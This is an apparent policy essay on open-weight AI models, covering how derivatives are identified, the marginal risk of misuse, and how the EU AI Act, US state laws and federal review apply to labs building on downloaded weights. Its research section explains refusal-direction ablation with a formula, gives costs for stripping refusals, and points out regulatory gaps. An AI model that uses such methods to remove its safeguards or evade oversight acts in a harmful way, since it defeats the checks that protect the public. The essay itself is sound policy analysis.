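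These results are good, but they would be less impressive if derivatives were rare. Suppose a test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If 100 of 1,000 products use a particular base model, the test will flag 85 correctly and 9 wrongly. If only 10 do, it will flag 8 or 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged products will be false positives.

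Distillation makes it even harder to identify a derivative by comparing answers, since a model trained on another's answers will resemble it without sharing any of its weights. Inkling, which was trained on Kimi K2.5's demonstrations, might look like a derivative for this reason. Heavy further training probably hides a real connection, and Composer 2.5 likely had far more of it than the small derivatives in Nikolić's study. For a hosted product, similar answers are a good reason to ask the company about the model's origin, but they are rarely proof. The committees would like buyers to receive an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product, which would make much of this testing unnecessary.

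### Marginal risk

Even when investigators can link an open-weight model to a crime, the model may have made little difference. Marginal risk is the harm that an open release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for estimating the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst identifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of what the open model adds, considers how easily society could defend against that, and states the remaining uncertainties. Most of the earlier misuse studies they examined had skipped some of these steps. For instance, a study might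 show that a model could describe a dangerous pathogen without checking whether a search engine gave the same information. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to judge the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view in July 2024 and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

Sexual images were already an exception. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who make this material run the models themselves, so no host can block their requests.

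The evidence on language models has grown stronger in 2026, though more for capability than for harm. The chairmen's foreword to the House report describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, running on a DeepSeek model. This is a serious case, and breaking into several institutions within days suggests that automation helped. But DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models, and if the attacker used that service, the downloadable weights may have added nothing. Estimating the marginal risk of open weights would also require knowing roughly how far the attacker could have got with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

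Zhipu's model is better evidence that the marginal risk is growing. The American developer that tested it judged its hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release only five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimates that it cost $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Someone Anthropic would have turned away could therefore get similar help for a few thousand dollars. Defenders can use the same model, and nobody has measured which side gains more.

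Some analysts doubt that marginal risk is the right measure. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities and not only by how far they are from American ones. A bank deciding how much to spend on security needs to know what attackers can do, whichever release made it possible. Marginal risk is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish another model.

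Waiting for proof of harm could also take too long. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should also use modelling, historical comparison and adversarial testing, and they recommend systems for reporting adverse events after release. For open-weight models, adverse-event reports would be most useful if they named the base model and recorded whether the attacker ran it privately or through a host. Without those details, the Korean case would remain ambiguous even if many similar cases were reported.

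### Research that depends on having the weights

The benefits of open weights for safety are easier to document than the harms, because researchers publish their work and criminals don't.

Outsiders can use released weights to check the companies that host them. In 2024, Irena Gao and colleagues at Stanford compared answers from 31 commercial Llama services with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven gave measurably different answers, which can happen when a host compresses a model to save money. Customers of a closed model would struggle to run this test because they have no reference copy.

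Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights even more. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues fed harmful and harmless requests to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and recorded the internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The average difference between the two groups gave a direction, r, associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from each activation x:

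x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here r has length 1, and r · x measures how far the activation points in the refusing direction. Removing this one component made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

This important finding showed how fragile trained refusals are and gave hobbyists a cheap way to remove them without fine-tuning. Many of the uncensored models now on Hugging Face were made with this technique.

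Other work has been more clearly protective. After Betley's experiment, a team including Anna Soligo and Edward Turner deliberately produced the same broad misbehaviour in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found an internal direction associated with the misbehaviour, and removing it also reduced the misbehaviour in versions of the model trained on different harmful data. Casper and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

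Open-weight models now dominate academic AI research as a whole. At the latest editions of three leading conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed models by three to one, according to 凤凰网. Researchers therefore risk learning a lot about systems that differ from the most capable ones. On a test of scientific computing work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, so a problem that appears only in a model good at research might not show up in open-weight models until later.

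### Who gains power

Supporters also argue that open models spread power more widely. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them, so the project is more about local control than unrestricted access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained an openly licensed language model on publicly funded supercomputers. The project needed that computing power, which downloading a free model doesn't provide.

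DoorDash may be the best commercial example. It can replace most of its models almost immediately, which gives it a strong bargaining position with any one supplier, and it didn't need to train a model to gain that position. The advantage lasts only as long as several developers keep publishing the weights of good models.

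## Whether existing rules reach a lab that builds on another's model

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties. When a lab starts from downloaded weights, its duties can depend on whether the law counts the upstream developer's compute as well as the lab's own.

Suppose a lab uses about as much compute as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. Its base model took about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2.5. The lab added about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of about 4.1 × 10^25. Like Cursor, it keeps the weights private, and it sells the model in Europe and the United States.

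### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. They make an exception for narrow models, such as one that can only transcribe speech. The lab would find it hard to argue that a coding model is narrow if the model kept most of Kimi K2.5's general abilities.

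The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this class once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

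A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test for this is:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The threshold is a third of 6.1 × 10^24, or about 2.0 × 10^24. The example lab used about 17 times that amount, so it is a provider. In July 2025, the Commission thought few modifications would exceed the threshold and called it "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2 probably exceeded it eight months later.

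The lab's model also has systemic risk under the Act. The Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights, so the total is four times the threshold. The lab's own compute would exceed the threshold even without the base. However, Cursor may have compared chip time rather than operations, so its figures could overstate the lab's compute. If the lab added between 3.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the model would cross the threshold only with the base included.

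The guidelines partly explain how to count the compute used in reinforcement learning. For the systemic-risk total, a developer must include the compute it used to generate private training data, even data it later discarded. This probably covers the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A developer working from chip records must multiply chip hours by the speed the chips actually reached, so hours spent waiting for memory don't inflate the total. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. A lab could therefore learn a great deal from a frontier model while counting almost none of the compute used to train it.

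The lab could contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Cursor would have difficulty showing this because it has advertised scores within two points of the best closed models. Good safeguards wouldn't help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

#### The open-source exemptions

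A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

The example lab gets no exemption because it keeps its weights private. Moonshot may have qualified with Kimi K2.5, because the licence only requires very large products to display the model's name, and the Commission accepts attribution conditions. Kimi K3 should not qualify, because its licence requires a separate commercial agreement above a certain scale, which the Commission doesn't accept.

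#### Gaps in the one-third test

Suppose a lab adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model that took 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the lab's addition is only 28% of the base model's compute, so the lab isn't a provider by the one-third test, and the upstream developer's model is below the threshold. Neither company would have the stricter duties. The same gap can occur with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

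The test also works badly for tampering, because a developer can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still act in such a case, since the ratio is only an indication of whether the risk has changed significantly.

If a lab can't find out or estimate how much compute went into its base model, and that model doesn't have systemic risk, the test's compute limit falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP. That much compute on H100s costs about $73,000 at October 2026 prices, compared with $4.5 million for a third of Kimi K2.5's training compute. A lab can also become the provider without modifying the model if the upstream developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the lab puts the model into a product sold there.

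Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes, but it didn't delay these powers. The EU's AI Office expects to talk to companies first and use formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The threshold could also change, since an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

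### California, New York and Illinois

The main American state laws use a threshold ten times higher. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example lab's total is 41% of that, so the law doesn't apply to it, whether or not the base model's compute is counted.

For a larger project, SB 53's wording leaves some doubt about whether a lab that builds on another company's model is a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model includes the compute for "the original training run" and for any later modifications the developer makes to an earlier model, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads as a cumulative total. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If a lab adds 9 × 10^25 operations to a base model that another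 company trained with 9 × 10^25, the combined total is far above the threshold, although neither company reached it alone.

Both readings have awkward results. If the base model's compute counts towards the lab's total, anyone who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model already above 10^26 operations could become a frontier developer. If it doesn't count, two companies could together put nearly twice the threshold compute into a model and both stay outside the law.

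Some of the law's requirements also depend on revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, so Cursor's revenue is now combined with SpaceX's. If Grok 4.5 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, as the earlier estimate suggests, the law clearly covers the joint model, even though it did not cover Composer 2.5.

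SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but some of its duties have little effect after a release. For example, a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, but that security doesn't help once the weights are public. When assessing marginal risk, a developer can disregard dangerous information from its model if the public can already get it elsewhere, but not if the other source is a foundation model such as Kimi K3.

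California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

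New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it has the same revenue test. The example lab is therefore outside this law too. Before the amendment that aligned it with California's law, the act was broader and covered some models distilled from frontier models once the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

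Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both the original training run and material modifications to an earlier model count toward its 10^26 threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The example lab has no duties under this law either.

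These laws may cover more labs soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### How much a lab can add to Kimi K2.5

The table shows what happens as a lab adds more compute to the same base. The costs assume the same H100 speed and price as the earlier estimates.

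| Compute the lab adds (FLOP) | Approximate rental cost | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.0 × 10^24 | Up to $4.5 million | Not a provider | No duties |
| 2.0 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^24 | $4.5 million to $8.6 million | Provider | No duties |
| 3.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 | $8.6 million to $22 million | Systemic risk, because the base counts | No duties |
| 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^25 | $22 million to $206 million | Systemic risk, even without the base | No duties |
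| 9.4 × 10^25 to 10^26 | $206 million to $220 million | Systemic risk, even without the base | Depends on whether the base counts |
| More than 10^26 | More than $220 million | Systemic risk, even without the base | Frontier developer |

Composer 2.5 is in the fourth row, but most companies that adapt a model are in the first. For example, Thomson Reuters' final training run cost less than $450,000, which would buy about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at these rates. That is probably far less than a third of the compute used to train the Qwen model it started from.

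In the United States, a lab could spend $200 million on improving Kimi K2.5 without taking on any duties under the three state laws. Counting the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 itself hardly affects this, because it is so small compared with the threshold. Whether the base model's compute counts will matter much more when labs start from open models that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP or more to train.

### Federal practice in the United States

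The federal government uses a model's capabilities, rather than a compute threshold, to decide which models its voluntary testing covers. President Trump set up this testing in a June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, and it doesn't mention open weights.

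Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the press. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open models made by American companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models, without limiting it to American ones.

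*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was not known which models it covers or who can see it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to large companies but largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right has asked for it to be published. Secrecy is a particular problem for a small lab, which can ask the government about its own model but can't read the rules beforehand and plan around them.

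The example lab would probably count as the developer of a closed American model, even though it started from an open Chinese one. Whether the framework applied would depend on the model's hacking ability. If the lab published the weights instead, the reported exemption would apply. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its weights, which can't be undone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Several publish weights, so the commitments could improve the testing of some base models. But Harvey, Thomson Reuters and Moonshot are not among the six, and the Accord covers Cursor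 only through its owner, if at all.

### Should open weights be exempt from the review?

The exemption for open models fits the administration's aim of limiting security risks without slowing American companies in their competition with China. A 30-day wait matters more when a new lab's main advantage is a base model only a few months old. The government also can't compel Chinese developers to take part in the review, so including open models would mostly burden American developers. The strongest American open model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models. On that evidence, the government would learn little from testing Ergo that it hadn't already learned from testing closed models.

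Outside researchers can also examine public weights without the government's help.

The case against the exemption is stronger for models close to the frontier. Nobody can withdraw an open model, so government testing is of little use unless it finds any danger before release. In British tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well at hacking as Mythos 5, which also weakens the argument that open models are too far behind to matter. K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so ending the exemption wouldn't have brought it into the American review, but an American lab could publish a similar model.

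Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that exempt models may face review later if their capabilities increase sharply. Later review would help if the government acted before the more capable version was released. Hacking ability can also rise unexpectedly during post-training, as it did at Moonshot, so someone would have to test an exempt model to find out that it should no longer be exempt.

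### Pending bills and the disclosure plan

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

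Liability would give downstream labs a good reason to test their models, but it would also raise difficult questions about who is responsible for what a derivative model does. If Composer 2.5 broke into a company's servers, a court might have to decide whether the behaviour came from Moonshot's training or Cursor's, and the two companies hold different parts of the evidence.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development. It had not become law either, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

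The Trump administration is also considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report of 18 November carried in The Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. Reuters' sources saw it as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

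Airbnb responded that most of its AI work uses American models, and that the few Chinese models it uses run through approved American providers. Disclosure would fill part of the tracking gap that the House committees found, but only for models from one country. It would not show whether a company had tested its derivative. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

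### Why downloaded weights weaken oversight

A regulator can learn about a very large training run in advance, because the developer must reserve thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. When a lab starts from downloaded weights, most or all of the training has already happened, often in another country. A lab that adds 5% to Kimi K2.5's training needs only about 500 H100s for 20 days, which looks like an ordinary cloud contract.

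Regulators also lose the ability to correct mistakes, because even a Commission order to recall a model from the EU market wouldn't delete copies on private machines. They have a growing number of developers to watch, and the most important derivatives may be private, like Composer.

A pause on large training runs would have a similar weakness, because labs could keep using and modifying the weights they already had. If the pause applied only above 10^26 FLOP, a lab could repeat the whole Composer 2.5 project, including the base, with less than half the compute limit. Open models might move closer to the frontier, because closed labs would have stopped their large runs while others continued with post-training and distillation. A pause would still slow these other labs eventually. They would get no new generation of base models, and it is uncertain how much later training can improve an old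 one.

### Clouds, fine-tuning services and hosts

The best reply to this argument is that a lab trying to build something much better than its base still needs a lot of compute. The example lab's own training would occupy 10,000 H100s for nearly four months, and a cloud company would notice a customer of that size. Cursor needed Fireworks AI to run its model during reinforcement learning, and Harvey also worked with Fireworks AI to train Tenet. Governments could therefore place duties on a fairly small number of suppliers instead of trying to find every lab.

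In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers keep records of large customers, help verify what those customers report, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting off access. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers training certain large models. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying order on AI a year later.

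Fine-tuning services can see more than an ordinary cloud provider because they often handle the training data and know which base model a customer chose, so they could refuse to train on dangerous material. Hosts also have some influence, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs expensive servers and few people can offer it to a large public by themselves. Moonshot's K3 licence adds some private control by requiring large commercial hosts to have an agreement with the company. But the licence mainly protects Moonshot's revenue, and criminals will ignore it.

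These controls are much weaker against someone who only wants to remove a safeguard. By the earlier estimate, restoring knowledge that a developer had filtered out costs about $7,400, or eight H100s for two weeks. The same chips could be used to train a customer-service bot, so a supplier could catch this only by inspecting the work itself, which would worry every customer with confidential data. SpaceX and other companies with their own data centres don't need a cloud supplier, and labs can rent computing power abroad.

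Better algorithms will also make serious projects harder to spot. If the same computing goes 2.8 times as far each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a lab could match the results of a 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP training run with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. A fixed compute threshold would then miss projects it now covers. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then cover more companies.

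Monitoring suppliers is therefore a promising way to detect labs that want to advance a model's capabilities. To address misuse by individuals, regulators have to rely much more on safeguards applied before the weights are released.

### Comparing the proposals

Staged release is the only one of the main proposals that takes effect before the weights become public. A developer first offers the model through its own service, then gives the weights to selected testers, and publishes them if no serious problem appears. The delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws that the model can find. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November.

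Staged release would leave new labs starting further behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and withholding them for another 90 days would have nearly doubled that gap. The delay also achieves less if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, so staged release needs agreement among the leading open developers, including the Chinese ones.

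Duties on downstream developers are the closest fit for a new lab. The EU already has such duties, and the Commission limits the required documentation to the modification, so the lab doesn't have to reconstruct Moonshot's training. That limit makes sense for documentation but less sense for safety testing, which has to cover the whole model. The Act requires the lab to do that testing if the model has systemic risk, but usually not if the lab falls below the one-third threshold.

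A capability-based trigger would apply to any model that could, for example, carry out a cyberattack on its own, regardless of who trained it, how much compute they used or what it cost. Anthropic's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, uses this kind of trigger, and the June order partly does. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

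The rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to test a model before knowing whether it is covered. A worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss can cost more than a small lab's entire final training run. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer hoping to stay below the trigger has little reason to try hard. Compute is much easier to estimate in advance. A reasonable compromise would be to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models need a cheap standard test, and to reserve expensive tests for models that do well on it. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues also recommended combining compute with other measures for most purposes.

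The first step of such a scheme should count the base model's compute, since the derivative has the base model's abilities. To keep the burden low, a lab that made only small changes could rely on the upstream developer's results from testing abilities, as long as it checked that its own training hadn't weakened the safeguards.

Finally, governments could require labs to register derivatives. A complete register would be nearly useless because most entries would be trivial copies. A smaller one could cover models that pass the one-third test or serve a large number of users, and record the base model, the amount of further training and the safety tests. If such a register had existed in March 2026, outsiders wouldn't have had to work out for themselves that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. A regulator could also use it to identify which companies to contact when researchers found a serious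 flaw in a popular base model. Registration wouldn't stop a dangerous release, and people who intend harm wouldn't register.
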